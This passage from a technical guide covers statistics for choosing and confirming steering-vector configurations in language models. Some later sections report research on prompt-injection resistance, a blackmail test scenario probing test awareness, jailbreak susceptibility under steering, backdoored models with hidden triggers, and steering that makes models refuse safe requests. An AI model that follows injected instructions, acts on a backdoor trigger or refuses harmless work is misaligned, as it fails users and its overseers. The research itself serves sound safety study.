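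Some Bayesian statisticians see less of a problem. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) argues that if the prior is right, a posterior probability means the same thing no matter when the experimenter stops. In its tests, continuous monitoring led to more reported differences, but the share that were false did not rise. The argument is sound, but it requires a realistic prior for how much configurations differ, and an engineer searching for a new behaviour rarely has one.

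### Intervals that hold at every sample size

An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average and contains the true mean 95% of the time at any one sample size chosen in advance. If someone keeps recomputing the interval as samples accumulate, it will eventually miss the true mean. As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains, a 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true mean.

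Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a version that needs only a calculator. If the tails of the scores are no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the interval after t scores is

average ± 1.7σ × √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)) / t),

where α is the permitted chance that any interval misses. The ln ln(2t) term makes the interval wider, relative to the standard error, as the number of looks grows. With σ = 0.30 and α = 0.05, the half-widths are:

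| Prompts | Ordinary interval | Confidence sequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.059 | 0.12 |
| 500 | 0.026 | 0.055 |
| 2,000 | 0.013 | 0.028 |

The engineer can now check the results after every prompt and stop for any reason without raising the error rate. However, the interval is about twice as wide as an ordinary one, so narrowing it to a given width takes roughly four times as many responses. Howard and colleagues recommend other versions that are slightly narrower but harder to compute. One of these stays within twice the ordinary width over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

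Online businesses already use the method. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a service at Adobe that lets customers monitor their experiments continuously, and reports results from thousands of real experiments. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) developed p-values that also remain valid under continuous monitoring, for the same purpose.

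### What equal division can guarantee

The simplest guarantee avoids repeated looks altogether. The engineer fixes the number of responses in advance, gives every configuration that many, and picks the highest average. Hoeffding's inequality covers scores between 0 and 1 whatever their distribution. The chance that an average of n scores misses its true mean by h or more is at most

2 × exp(−2nh²).

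Suppose the engineer wants a configuration within 0.1 of the best, with 95% confidence. If every average is within 0.05 of its true mean, the winner can be at most 0.1 worse than the best, because in the worst case the winner's average is 0.05 too high and the best configuration's is 0.05 too low. Adding up the chances of a miss over all 135 configurations and keeping the total below 5% requires

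n = ln(2 × 135 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 1,720

responses each, or some 232,000 in all. That is 174 GPU-hours, while the engineer has 3.75.

Testing three finalists instead of 135 configurations requires 958 responses for each, or about 2,900 in total. Most of the saving comes from testing fewer configurations, since the number of responses for each one falls by less than half.

The guarantee for the finalists is only that the winner is within 0.1 of the best of those three. If successive halving dropped a configuration at 0.75 and kept three at 0.60, the guarantee still holds, but the engineer ends up with a configuration 0.15 worse than the one dropped. The guarantee also depends on the finalists' scores being a fair sample. The scores that made them finalists are not a fair sample, because a configuration is more likely to survive if its early prompts went well.

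One remedy is to compare the finalists on fresh prompts. When halving reaches three configurations, it has used 3,622 pulls on the first 261 prompts, leaving 1,739 search prompts unused. The remaining 1,378 pulls give each finalist 459 new responses, enough to guarantee that the chosen configuration is within 0.14 of the best finalist. Guaranteeing 0.1 would take about 1,500 pulls beyond the budget.

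Alternatively, the engineer can keep the old scores and use a bound that would hold for whichever three configurations survived. That bound must cover all 135 configurations, which takes 1,720 responses per configuration. Each finalist already has 261 and would need about 1,460 more, so discarding the old scores requires fewer new responses.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest possible scores, with a standard deviation of 0.50. If the scores followed a bell curve with a known standard deviation of 0.30, each finalist would need only 345 fresh responses, and the original budget would be enough.

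### Using the same prompts for every configuration

The comparisons above treat each average separately, but the engineer mostly cares about differences. For two configurations with the same standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ between their scores on the same prompt,

variance of the difference = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

With σ = 0.30, the variance of the difference between two configurations' scores is 0.18 when they use separate prompts. If they share prompts and their scores have a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls to 0.072, a cut of 60%. The number of prompts needed to detect a given difference falls by almost the same proportion. If the true means differ by 0.05, a confidence sequence for the difference typically excludes zero after about 1,230 prompts when the configurations use separate prompts, and after about 480 when they share them.

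The engineer has to choose a bound that takes advantage of this. Hoeffding's inequality depends only on the range of the scores, and a difference between two scores can be anywhere from −1 to 1. Applied directly to paired differences, it requires twice as many prompts as it does for unpaired scores, even when the correlation is strong. Howard and colleagues also give a confidence sequence whose width depends on the observed variance. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) gives another that also adapts to the variance and makes weaker assumptions, but its guarantee is approximate and needs a reasonably large sample.

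The correlation could also be low or negative. If one layer works on factual questions and another on requests for feedback, prompts that suit the first will tend to be hard for the second. With a correlation of −0.2, sharing prompts would increase the variance of the difference by 20%. Such pairs are probably rare among neighbouring layers, which are usually the hardest to tell apart.

### LUCB

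Kalyanakrishnan, Tewari and colleagues (2012), in *PAC Subset Selection in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits*, introduced LUCB, which is named after the lower and upper confidence bounds that it compares. To find one configuration within ε of the best, it works as follows:

1. Score every configuration once.
2. Compute each configuration's average and the bounds on either side of it.
3. Call the configuration with the highest average the leader. Among the rest, call the one with the highest upper bound the challenger.
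4. Stop and return the leader if the challenger's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by less than ε.
5. Otherwise, score one more response from each of the two, and return to step 2.

For example, three configurations might stand like this:

| Configuration | Average | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.70 |

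A is the leader. C is the challenger, even though B has a higher average, because C has had fewer pulls and its true average might still be as high as 0.70. C's upper bound exceeds A's lower bound by 0.06, so the search stops if ε is 0.1. If ε is 0.05, the search tests A and C again.

The half-width of the bounds in the original method is

√(ln(1.25 K t⁴ / δ) / (2u)),

where K is the number of configurations, t the round and u the number of pulls of that configuration. These bounds are very cautious. With 135 configurations and δ = 0.05, the half-width in round 10,000 is still 0.11 for a configuration that has used all 2,000 prompts. The search could stop then only if the leader were ahead by 0.11. Howard and colleagues' formula, with α divided by 135 and σ set to 0.50 to cover any scores between 0 and 1, gives a half-width of 0.059, and a lead of 0.02 would be enough.

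The stopping rule is correct however the engineer allocates responses among the configurations, as long as the bounds hold for all configurations and sample sizes at once. An engineer could let halving allocate the responses and use LUCB's rule to check whether the result is already good enough. For a guarantee over all 135 configurations, the rule must also include the upper bounds of those that halving dropped. Many of these have only four responses and very high upper bounds, so the check will nearly always fail unless the engineer tests them more.

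Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues prove that the expected number of pulls is less than

292 H ln(H/δ) + 16,

where H adds up 1/(gap)² over all configurations, counting any gap below ε/2 as ε/2. The formula correctly implies that poor configurations take few pulls. As a forecast it is useless. On the bell curve used earlier, H is about 4,400 and the limit is nearly 15 million pulls, which is 63 times as many as equal division needs.

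### How the gaps set the cost

Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, worked out the smallest number of pulls that any method could need. Consider a method whose chance of naming the wrong arm is at most δ on every problem. It must collect enough evidence to rule out every other set of true means in which a different arm would be best. The hardest of these alternatives to rule out is the one that changes the true means least, usually by lowering the leader and raising a close rival until they meet. The expected number of pulls is at least

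T* × kl(δ, 1 − δ).

The second factor depends only on the permitted error, and is 2.65 for δ = 0.05. The first depends on the arms. For normally distributed scores, T* has no simple formula, but it lies between S and 2S, where

S = sum over all arms of 2σ² / (gap)²,

and the best arm counts with the gap to the runner-up.

The four configurations used to illustrate halving have true means of 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.50. With σ = 0.30, S is 72 + 72 + 18 + 4.5 = 166.5. Solving Garivier and Kaufmann's equations gives a T* of 313, so no method can be 95% reliable with fewer than about 830 pulls on average. To reach that figure, a method would have to divide its pulls like this:

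| True mean | Share of pulls | Pulls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 46% | 384 |
| 0.65 | 46% | 380 |
| 0.60 | 7% | 54 |
| 0.50 | 1% | 12 |

Almost all the work goes into separating the two leaders. Changing the list shows how much depends on them:

| Configurations | Fewest pulls, best division | Fewest pulls, equal division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original four | 830 | 1,530 |
| With the runner-up at 0.69 instead of 0.65 | 19,100 | 38,200 |
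| With fifty more at 0.30 | 980 | 20,600 |

Raising the runner-up's score by 0.04 multiplies the number of pulls needed by 23, while adding fifty poor configurations takes only 150 more pulls. An adaptive search can therefore handle a longer shortlist with few extra pulls if the extra layers are bad. When two configurations tie exactly for first place, no number of pulls is enough to name a single best one. Accepting any configuration within ε of the best avoids this problem. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (Kaufmann and Garivier, 2017) describes this approach in its review of the field.

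For all 135 configurations on the bell curve, finding the single best one with 95% confidence takes at least roughly 3,300 pulls. A budget of 5,000 could therefore be enough in principle, but known methods need much more.

### Track-and-Stop

Garivier and Kaufmann's own method, Track-and-Stop, approaches the lower bound as δ shrinks toward zero. It estimates the ideal division of pulls and tries to follow it:

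1. Score every configuration at least once.
2. Treat the current averages as the true means, and compute the ideal share of pulls for each configuration.
3. If any configuration has had fewer than √t − K/2 of the t pulls so far, test the one with the fewest.
4. Otherwise, test the configuration that is furthest behind its ideal share.
5. Compare the leader with every other configuration, using the stopping rule below. Return the leader if it passes every comparison, and go back to step 2 if it doesn't.

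Without step 3, a good configuration that got a few unlucky low scores early on could get a tiny ideal share, and the search might never test it again.

The stopping rule uses a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the scores fit the leader being ahead than they fit the rival being at least as good. For normally distributed scores, the logarithm of this ratio is

Z = (n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) × (difference in averages)² / (2σ²),

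where n₁ and n₂ are the two configurations' pulls. The search stops when Z for the leader against its closest rival exceeds

ln(2t(K − 1) / δ).

Suppose a search has spent 1,000 pulls on three configurations. The leader averages 0.70 over 400 pulls, and its closest rival averages 0.64 over 300. Then Z is 3.4, so the scores are about 31 times more likely if the leader is ahead than if it is not. In an ordinary test, this lead would be 2.6 standard errors and significant at the 1% level. But the stopping threshold is 11.3, equivalent to a lead of 4.8 standard errors, so the search continues. If the averages and shares of pulls stayed the same, it would stop after about 3,700 pulls in total.

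The threshold has to be this high because the rule applies after every pull and to every rival. Garivier and Kaufmann proved that this threshold keeps the chance of error below δ for scores of 0 or 1. They proved that a similar threshold works for other common distributions, but it contains a constant they don't specify. They also report that a much lower threshold, which their theorems don't cover, was still more cautious than necessary in simulations.

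They compared methods on two lists of options that score 0 or 1, with a permitted error of 10%. The first list has success rates of 0.50, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.40, and the second has 0.30, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18. These are the average numbers of pulls:

| Method | First list | Second list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Track-and-Stop | 4,052 | 1,406 |
| Elimination in rounds, likelihood-ratio test | 4,516 | 3,078 |
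| LUCB with tighter bounds | 8,437 | 2,716 |
| Elimination in rounds, separate bounds | 9,590 | 3,334 |

On the first list, most of the saving comes from the test. Elimination in rounds, which gives each surviving option the same number of pulls, needs less than half as many pulls in total when it uses the likelihood ratio instead of separate bounds. On the second list, the division of pulls matters more, because the best option is well ahead of four similar ones and should get more pulls than any of them. An engineer with a few finalists could get much of the benefit by testing them equally often and applying the likelihood-ratio rule.

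Track-and-Stop needs too many pulls to run on the full shortlist. Even if the ideal division of pulls were known from the start, it would need about 23,000 pulls for the 135 configurations, seven times the lower bound. About a quarter of these would go to the best configuration, which is more than the 2,000 prompts it has.

*Best Arm Identification with Unknown Post-Action Context Distribution* (Abouei, Shahverdikondori and colleagues, 2026) adapts Track-and-Stop to learn more from each trial when the trial produces an observable category that fully determines the distribution of the score. In steering, a classifier might label responses as honest, flattering or garbled. If responses with the same label had the same average score under every configuration, the engineer could pool them across configurations to estimate that average, and would then only have to estimate how often each configuration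 produced each label. The assumption is doubtful, because an honest answer from a strongly steered model may be worse than one from a lightly steered model.

### Stopping at a configuration that is good enough

The threshold and quality-floor goals described earlier each have their own stopping rule:

- To find one configuration above a threshold (good-arm identification), stop when any configuration's lower bound passes it.
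- To sort the whole list (thresholding), stop when every configuration's interval lies entirely above or below the threshold.
- To find the best configuration that meets a quality floor (constrained identification), stop when the leader's lower bound for quality is above the floor, and every rival is either below the floor or no better than the leader.

Suppose the utility threshold is 0.60 and a configuration's true mean is 0.70. The formula from Kano and colleagues gives 54 pulls, but a confidence sequence with σ = 0.30 that covers all 135 configurations at every sample size typically needs about 240 responses before its lower bound passes the threshold.

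This fits well with halving because the confidence sequences hold for every configuration at once. They stay valid even though halving chose which configurations to keep testing, and the engineer can reuse all the old scores. The budget of 5,000 pulls was too small to certify the best configuration, but it is enough to certify a good one. A surviving configuration at 0.70 passes by the end of the sixth round about 59% of the time, and by the end of the seventh about 98% of the time. By then the search has used between 3,600 and 4,250 pulls. With bounds that assume only that scores lie between 0 and 1, the same configuration passes about three-quarters of the time after all eight rounds.

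A quality floor needs its own bound. Suppose the engineer requires at least 90% of responses to be coherent, and a configuration achieves 97%. Hoeffding's inequality requires more responses than necessary here because it doesn't account for how little shares close to 100% vary from sample to sample. *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection* (Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan, 2013) uses intervals based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easy two distributions are to tell apart. Such an interval needs about 27% as many responses as Hoeffding's inequality in this example. The engineer also has to split the permitted error between the utility and coherence bounds, which adds few responses.

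When the list is very long, the engineer can aim for a configuration from the top few per cent. *Exploring k out of Top ρ Fraction of Arms in Stochastic Bandits* (2018) and *PAC Identification of Many Good Arms in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) study versions of this goal. A random draw of 29 configurations contains at least one from the top tenth 95% of the time, whether the full list has 135 entries or 100,000. This goal is therefore attractive for attention heads and neurons, but only if configurations in the top tenth are useful, and if only 1% of heads have any effect, most of the top tenth do nothing.

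None of these rules is certain to stop within the budget, since a configuration whose true mean is almost exactly 0.60 could stay undecided through all 2,000 prompts. The method in *Exploring k out of Top ρ Fraction of Arms* caps the number of samples for this reason. An engineer who sets a cap has to allow for the search ending without an answer, as well as for success and failure.

### Stopping a model-based search

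Bayesian optimisation can stop when another trial no longer seems worth running. The usual measure is expected improvement, the average amount by which a new configuration might beat the current best, counting any shortfall as zero. In the earlier Gaussian process example, layer 30 is the current best, with a predicted utility of 0.57. Layer 31 has a predicted utility of 0.54 with an uncertainty of 0.07, which gives an expected improvement of 0.015. Layer 50 has a predicted utility of 0.44 with an uncertainty of 0.10, which gives 0.005. An engineer who requires an expected improvement of at least 0.01 for another trial would test layer 31, but would stop if only layer 50 were left.

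The search could also use a stopping rule like LUCB's. With bounds of twice the uncertainty, layer 31 could score as high as 0.68 and layer 30 as low as 0.49. This 0.19 difference exceeds 0.1, so the search would continue.

Both rules rely on the assumed correlations, so a search can stop without finding a narrow peak if those correlations imply smooth changes between layers. Robertson and colleagues used a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, which doesn't give an interval for a configuration's utility, and stopped every search after 50 trials.

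The engineer can get a firmer guarantee by treating configurations as separate arms. *Improving the Expected Improvement Algorithm* (2017) changes how expected improvement chooses trials and combines it with the likelihood-ratio stopping rule. As the permitted error goes to zero, the resulting method needs at most about twice as many trials as the best possible method.

Robertson and colleagues measure a search's speed by the number of trials it takes to reach 95% of the best utility it finds. This number can't serve as a stopping rule, because the best utility is known only when the search ends. It can also give the worse of two searches the better score. Suppose two 50-trial searches both reach a utility of 60 at trial 3. One finds nothing better, so its score is 3. The other finds a configuration with a utility of 90 at trial 40, so its score is 40. The measure is reasonable for comparing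 methods that end up with similar utilities, as Robertson and colleagues' two searches did on average.

Other applied work has the same limitation. *BandiK* (Millinghoffer, Formanek and colleagues, 2025) uses a bandit method to choose which tasks a neural network should learn together. It plots the method's errors relative to the arms that looked best at the end of the run, so the plots would not show whether those arms were wrong.

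### Where the assumptions fail

The guarantees in this section are theorems, so they hold exactly when their assumptions do. Steering violates several of them:

| Assumption | What happens in steering | Partial remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores are independent draws | Many prompts share a template or topic | Treat each group of related prompts as one draw |
| Scores follow a bell curve with known spread | Garbled text produces a spike at zero | Use bounds for scores between 0 and 1, or ones that adapt to the variance |
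| Arms are independent of each other | All configurations share prompts | Test paired differences |
| The supply of pulls is unlimited | Greedy decoding allows one useful pull per prompt | Write more prompts, or accept a larger ε |
| True means stay fixed | A hosted judge may change during the search | Fix the judge's version and rescore a sample |
| The list of arms is fixed | The engineer adds neighbours of the leaders | Count every possible addition in the bounds from the start |

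Testing configurations on the same prompts probably does little harm to the likelihood-ratio rule. Its proof assumes that the configurations' results are independent, but positive correlation makes the leader's measured advantage less noisy than it would be under independence, so the rule should stop later than necessary rather than too early. Separate bounds on each configuration, as in LUCB, remain valid with shared prompts.

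Related prompts are more dangerous because they make the engineer overconfident. Suppose the 2,000 prompts consist of 200 templates with 10 variations each, and scores within a template have a correlation of 0.3. The average is then only as precise as one from about 540 independent prompts, and every interval should be nearly twice as wide as one that assumes independence. *Optimal Best Markovian Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2019) extends Track-and-Stop to arms whose successive scores depend on each other, but its guarantee is up to four times looser. It also assumes that each observation depends only on the one before, which isn't true of shuffled templates.

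An engineer who rebuilds the steering vectors and repeats the search until a configuration passes also raises the chance of error, because any of the attempts may give a false success. If each search has a 5% chance of error, five searches on separate prompts have up to a 23% chance of at least one error. Confidence sequences don't protect against this unless the engineer divides the permitted error among the attempts in advance, for example by allowing 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and halving the allowance for each later attempt.

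## Confirming the chosen configuration and reporting a failed search

The configuration with the highest average in a search usually scored that high partly by luck, so the engineer has to test it again on new prompts. Other checks show whether the vector itself caused the improvement and whether it harmed anything else. If no configuration passed, the engineer has to work out how much of the search space the failure rules out.

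### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose all 110 configurations in a sweep have a true accuracy of 0.80, and the engineer tests each one on its own set of 50 questions. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.057. The highest of 110 draws from a bell curve is typically 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the winner would appear to score about

0.80 + 2.5 × 0.057 = 0.94.

An exact calculation gives 0.93, because scores this close to 1 don't quite follow a bell curve. Either way, the winner's lead is due entirely to luck and would disappear in a second test.

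Testing every configuration on the same questions reduces the inflation in the winner's score, because an easy set of questions raises all the scores together. If different configurations' scores on the same question have a correlation of 0.6, the winner would appear to score about 0.89.

The inflation is also smaller when each finalist has many scores. If the engineer in the running example divided the pulls equally among the 135 shortlisted configurations, the winner's average score would be about 0.73, but its true mean would be about 0.67. Successive halving gives each of the last two configurations 781 responses. If those two were equally good, the higher of their averages would overstate their true mean by only about 0.006.

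### Testing the frozen choice once

The engineer kept 500 prompts out of the search to confirm the chosen configuration. The engineer writes down the layer, vector, coefficient, decoding settings and judge before scoring that configuration once on all 500 prompts. With a standard deviation of 0.30, the 95% interval is the average score ± 0.026. An ordinary interval is enough because the engineer looks at the result only once.

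The unsteered model and the best plain instruction should answer the same 500 prompts. With a correlation of 0.6, the interval for the difference between two of these averages is ± 0.024. All three sets of responses take about 1.1 GPU-hours. The results might look like this:

| Condition | Utility on the 500 prompts |
| --- | --- |
| Chosen configuration | 0.66 |
| Best prompt | 0.62 |
| Unsteered model | 0.41 |

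Steering clearly beats doing nothing, but its lead over the prompt is somewhere between 0.02 and 0.06. The engineer should choose the prompt using the search data too, because luck also contributes to the score of the best of five prompts.

If the configuration fails and the engineer keeps trying runners-up on the same 500 held-out prompts, those prompts become search prompts. An engineer who wants a fallback can name three finalists in advance and widen each interval to ± 0.032, which keeps the chance that any of the three intervals misses its true value at about 5%. The held-out prompts should also come from different templates than the search prompts, or the test will mostly repeat the search.

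A confirmed result applies only to the coefficient tested. Hewitt trained a vector that steers toward different tasks at different coefficients, so an engineer who later increases the coefficient has a new configuration to test.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) splits 100 items into a training half and a test half. As a control, it runs the test half with a steering coefficient of zero, using the same software and judge as the steered runs, which takes little compute. With greedy decoding, any difference between this run and a steered run comes from the coefficient, while any difference between this run and the model's original responses comes from the software.

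An engineer can also decide in advance what would disqualify a vector. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) steered AI agents to ignore instructions that an attacker had hidden in a web page or document. The method keeps a vector only if it passes tests of its causal effect and of the model's abilities, with pass marks set beforehand. Across five models, the attack success rate on held-out cases fell from 0.21–1.00 to 0.00–0.17. Russinovich also reports that the steered model resisted in only 13 of 18 cases when the attacker changed just the details of an otherwise legitimate action, such as the recipient of a message.

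### How the same bias affects published comparisons

Researchers judge a layer shortlist by how much of the full sweep's gain it recovers. Selection bias can make that figure too high or too low, depending on which data the researchers use.

Suppose again that all 110 configurations have a true accuracy of 0.80, that 15 of them are on the shortlist, and that the unsteered model scores 0.50. If the researchers report scores on the same questions they used to choose a configuration, the sweep's winner scores 0.94 and the shortlist's winner 0.90, because the highest of 110 noisy scores is usually above the highest of 15. The shortlist then seems to recover only 90% of the gain, even though the two winners have the same true accuracy.

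Hundia and colleagues avoid this error in their multiple-choice tests by choosing layers and coefficients on 50 validation questions and reporting scores on another 50. The reported scores are therefore fair, but the layer that looked best on 50 questions is probably somewhat worse than the true best layer, so the shortlist probably recovers a little less of the possible gain than their medians suggest.

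The share of the gain that the shortlist recovers also means little when the gain is tiny. For sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B, the full sweep gained one question out of 50 and the shortlist lost two, so by the paper's formula the shortlist recovered −200% of the gain. The paper reports a median, which keeps such cases from dominating the summary.

### Comparing the vector with other vectors

Adding any large enough vector changes a model's output, so a better score doesn't show that the chosen vector's direction caused the improvement. The simplest control is to draw random vectors, scale them to the length of the chosen one and add them at the same site. If the chosen vector were no better than a random one, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of beating 19 random vectors. Testing 19 vectors on 100 prompts each takes 1,900 responses, or 1.4 GPU-hours.

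Random vectors often have very little effect. *Angular Steering* (2025) describes a method that rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector. When two random directions defined the plane, five of the six models tested showed little or no effect.

Random vectors are an easy control to beat. In a model with 4,096 numbers per token, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction, and the later layers may hardly use many random directions. A vector built from real activations is a harder test. *SteerCheck* (2026) examines one such control, made from the same contrastive pairs as the steering vector but with the sign of each difference chosen at random.

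For example, the three corrigibility pairs from the first section have differences of (2, 1), (3, −1) and (1, 3), which average (2, 1). Flipping the sign of the second gives (2, 1), (−3, 1) and (1, 3), which average (0, 1.67). The engineer then lengthens this vector by a third to match the original's length. The cosine between the two vectors is still 0.45, so some of the new vector's effect may come from the direction under test. Using more pairs doesn't remove this overlap, which depends on how closely the pairs agree. The engineer should therefore report the cosine along with the comparator's score.

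Vectors from unrelated contrastive pairs are another option. Smith's AI-generated news item, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, reports that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute steered GLM-5 to be less aware that a blackmail scenario was a test. Control vectors from unrelated pairs, such as ones about placing books, reportedly changed the blackmail rate as much. If that is right, the change can't be attributed to reduced awareness.

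### Reading what the steered model writes

The confirmation should use the kind of output that users will see, usually written answers. Even then, an automatic checker can miss changes in meaning. *How Language Models Choose Sides* reports in its appendix that one response passed the checker even though steering with a coefficient of 5 had distorted its meaning. Someone should therefore read a random sample of the steered responses.

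Asking a steered model about its own behaviour is no substitute for testing that behaviour. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same steering at the same strength while four models filled in questionnaires and while they performed risk-taking tasks. Across nine ways of building the steering vector, the directions that changed the models' answers were largely separate from those that changed their actions. A steered model may therefore describe itself as honest and still flatter users as much as before.

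The engineer should also reword some of the held-out prompts. Le and Le found that rewording can change which layer works best, so a configuration that passes only on the original wording isn't ready for use.

### Effects on other safety behaviours

A vector that reduces one unwanted behaviour can make another worse. Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide the checks into three levels:

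- General specificity: does the model keep its fluency and its unrelated abilities?
- Control specificity: does it keep behaviours closely related to the target?
- Robust specificity: does it keep those related behaviours when the inputs are unusual or hostile?

One of their experiments steered models to rely on a supplied document when it contradicts what they learned in training. This reduces a kind of hallucination in which the model ignores its source. The control test checked whether the model could still answer from memory without a document, and the robustness test supplied a distracting one. Steering made the models more faithful to relevant documents and mostly preserved fluency, general abilities and answers from memory. However, irrelevant documents misled the steered models more easily.

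In the other experiment, Goyal and Daumé III tried to stop models from refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. They tested five steering methods in four models of up to 8 billion parameters, using 500 queries for most tests and 2,500 for the robustness test. General abilities fell significantly in only one of the 20 combinations of method and model, and in most combinations the models kept refusing plainly harmful requests. But resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, fell in all 20, by 0.05 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

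The coefficient was chosen with refusals of harmful requests already taken into account. A quality floor measured on ordinary inputs may therefore give no protection on hostile ones.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found similar effects from vectors not intended to affect refusal. They steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters toward traits such as openness, self-awareness and sycophancy, and measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to 100 harmful requests. Without jailbreaks, steering usually changed the rate by less than 15 percentage points. When they added simple jailbreaks, some vectors raised it by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50.

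The cosine between the steering vector and the direction associated with refusal was a much better guide to the effect on unsafe answers than the names of the traits, which were a poor one. The correlation between this cosine and the effect was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models, but there was no relationship in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B. An engineer can compute the cosine for every shortlisted layer without generating any steered responses. Li and colleagues also removed the part of each steering vector that overlapped with the refusal direction, which consistently reduced this side effect.

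Steering toward sycophancy generally made the models less safe in these tests. Steering away from it might make them safer, but it might also make them refuse harmless requests, so the engineer should measure both effects.

Harm can also appear in behaviours with no obvious link to the target. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested five steering methods in three models on *SteeringSafety*, their benchmark of 18 datasets covering nine aspects of safety. They searched every second layer from a quarter to four fifths of the way through each network and, for methods that add a vector, whole-number coefficients from −3 to 3. They chose the configuration that did best on validation data, by default discarding any that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions.

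They measure success as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. A rise from 0.60 to 0.80 counts as 0.5, because it closes half of the gap to a perfect score. Side effects go into a separate figure, called entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)² over all other datasets).

If steering changes three other scores by 0, −0.02 and −0.30, the entanglement (the root mean square of the changes) is 0.17. Squaring gives large changes more weight, but it also counts improvements as harm, so an engineer should also list each change separately.

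All five methods had substantial side effects. Scores for social behaviours, including sycophancy, fell by as much as 76%. Steering against hallucination shifted the models' political answers by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. An engineer who tested only for hallucination would have missed these effects.

Even steering a model toward caution can do harm. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), strengthening one learned feature raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 58% to 96%, but it also raised refusals of safe prompts from 6% to 68% and lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test from 69% to 36%. Steering only when a classifier judged the prompt unsafe avoided most of this harm, with the model refusing 86% of unsafe prompts and 9% of safe ones.

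A good average can hide the problem. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steering against social stereotypes suppressed stereotyped outputs as intended in pretrained models, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs.

Checking nine other behaviours on 100 prompts each, with and without steering, requires 1,800 responses. These take 1.35 GPU-hours, or about a third of the search budget. The check would reveal drops as large as the worst ones in these studies, but could easily miss a drop of a few percentage points.

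### When no configuration passes

Suppose an engineer draws 50 of the 540 configurations at random and none reaches the threshold. If a share p of all configurations worked, the chance of missing them all would be

(1 − p)⁵⁰.

The chance that every sampled configuration fails falls to 5% when p, the fraction of configurations that work, is 0.058. At 95% confidence, up to about 6% of the space, or 31 of the 540 configurations, could still work. Sampling without repeats lowers this limit slightly, to 29.

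The calculation assumes that the test never misses a working configuration. If noise makes it miss one in five, the limit rises to about 39. The 50 configurations must also be a random sample of the whole space. A failed search over 15 shortlisted layers is not evidence about the other 45, and the formula does not apply to a model-based search because its trials are not chosen at random.

Random sampling is weakest against a single narrow peak. If only one of the 540 configurations works, 50 random trials find it 9% of the time, and the engineer would need 513 trials to find it 95% of the time. An engineer can describe a failed search in three ways, and each needs different evidence:

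| Claim | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- |
| None found | The search ended and no configuration passed |
| None at this budget | An estimate of how often a search of this size would find a working configuration |
| None exists | An upper bound below the threshold for every configuration |

For the middle claim, the engineer can use the earlier calculations for halving. With separate prompts, a configuration at 0.70 has roughly a 7% chance of being eliminated in the first three rounds. If it remains at the end, its lower bound will almost certainly pass a threshold of 0.60. The search would therefore find such a configuration about nine times in ten, so a failed search is good evidence that the shortlist contains none. However, the search could easily miss a configuration at 0.62.

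Even "none exists" applies only to the vectors, coefficients, prompts and judge in the search.

A bug can also make a behaviour seem hard to control. If the software never adds the vector, every configuration scores the same as the unsteered model. With greedy decoding, the engineer can catch this by checking that a strongly steered response differs from the response at a coefficient of zero. Steering a behaviour already known to be steerable in the same model tests the rest of the process, including the judge.

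### Backdoors that steering did not switch off

*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) reports an informative failure. The 16 models studied had up to 8 billion parameters and contained backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a hidden trigger appears in the prompt. The researchers tried to switch the backdoors off by steering, without knowing the trigger.

Steering along a direction built from six questions that Anthropic had earlier used to detect backdoored models worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. The experiments also showed that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

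A direction built from the trigger worked better, though someone who suspects a backdoor wouldn't normally know the trigger. Steering could therefore influence the backdoors at least to some extent, and a lack of suitable sites can't fully explain the first direction's poor results. The failure to find one push that works for a whole family of models also leaves open whether a separate search for each model would succeed. The evidence supports reporting "none found" for this approach, but not "none exists".

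Related methods have similar limits. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the investigator knows the harmful action but not the trigger. They learned steering vectors that produce the action, then looked for the trigger among the features those vectors resemble. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares detection methods on a benchmark and finds that some can flag a poisoned model, but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

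### Models that resist steering

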